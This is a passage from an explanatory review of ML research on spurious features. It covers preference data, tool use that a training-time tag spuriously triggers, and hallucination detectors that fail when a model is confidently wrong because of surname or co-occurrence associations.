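To build a tie, someone has to know which feature is spurious and how to change it without changing the quality of the response. For sentence patterns, a tie might be the same answer written with two different patterns, but Moya and colleagues did not test this. Using more models to generate the preference pairs may also help. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that spurious features are more likely when only a few models generate the pairs. For instance, if one model writes every preferred response, its style can predict which response is preferred.

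Reinforcement learning can also link a spurious feature to an action instead of an answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to use web search and a Python interpreter on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. They put a tag resembling a web-index label on the factual questions only. On school maths problems, which do not need a search, the trained model searched 40.1% of the time with the tag and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so a test of final answers would barely have revealed the effect.

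Putting programming tags on the maths problems did not produce a similar habit with Python. During training, the model improved at the factual questions but hardly at the maths, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a model associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well. The cue's meaning also mattered, since programming tags on factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. Another cue, an instruction about answer format, had an effect of 11.7 points when 80% of the examples containing it were factual questions, but no effect at 70%. Penalising each tool call that a second model judged unnecessary almost eliminated the habit. Each result comes from one training run.

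### Errors that look like knowledge

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. Many detectors look for signs of uncertainty, on the assumption that a model is less confident when guessing. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong et al., 2025) showed that this assumption fails when a spurious feature makes the model confident in its guess.

They trained small models on descriptions of invented people, with details such as birthplace and employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined a detail, and otherwise the detail was random. A model that has never seen a person can still use the surname. If there are n possible cities, the best guess has a probability of

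ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

With 100 cities, this is 1% when ρ is 0 and 90.1% when ρ is 0.9. A detector that flags every answer below 50% would catch all the guesses when ρ is 0 and none when ρ is 0.9.

Wang and colleagues tested detectors based on the model's probabilities, its attention and its internal activations. Some worked well when ρ was 0, but performance fell sharply as ρ rose. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective, and larger models, up to about a billion parameters, did no better than smaller ones. For the main detection test, the researchers invented unfamiliar people by changing the middle names of people in the training data. A detector therefore had to recognise that the model did not know the person, however good a clue the surname was.

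Wang and colleagues found a similar effect with sentence patterns when they linked questions about one detail, such as profession, to a fixed template. A detector based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to the model, worked almost perfectly without this link but failed badly when it was strong. The models also refused fewer questions about unknown people. Familiar phrasing can therefore make a model's lack of knowledge harder to detect, as well as prompt a wrong answer.

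To test existing models, the researchers used difficult factual questions and estimated the strength of each association from how often the names in the question and answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 reported more confidence and gave more consistent answers when the association was stronger. In two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, detectors became less accurate as the association grew stronger, and most were barely better than chance for the strongest associations. This evidence is less direct, because names that often appear together may differ in other ways from names that do not.

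A model was asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Articles mentioning "computer scientist" overlapped about eight times as much with articles mentioning the wrong society as with those mentioning the right one.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly will not expose an error it makes every time. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) proposes changing keywords in the question and measuring how the model's response changes, which can reveal when an answer depends on a misleading association. The method is less suited to arithmetic, where errors do not necessarily come from associations between names and keywords.
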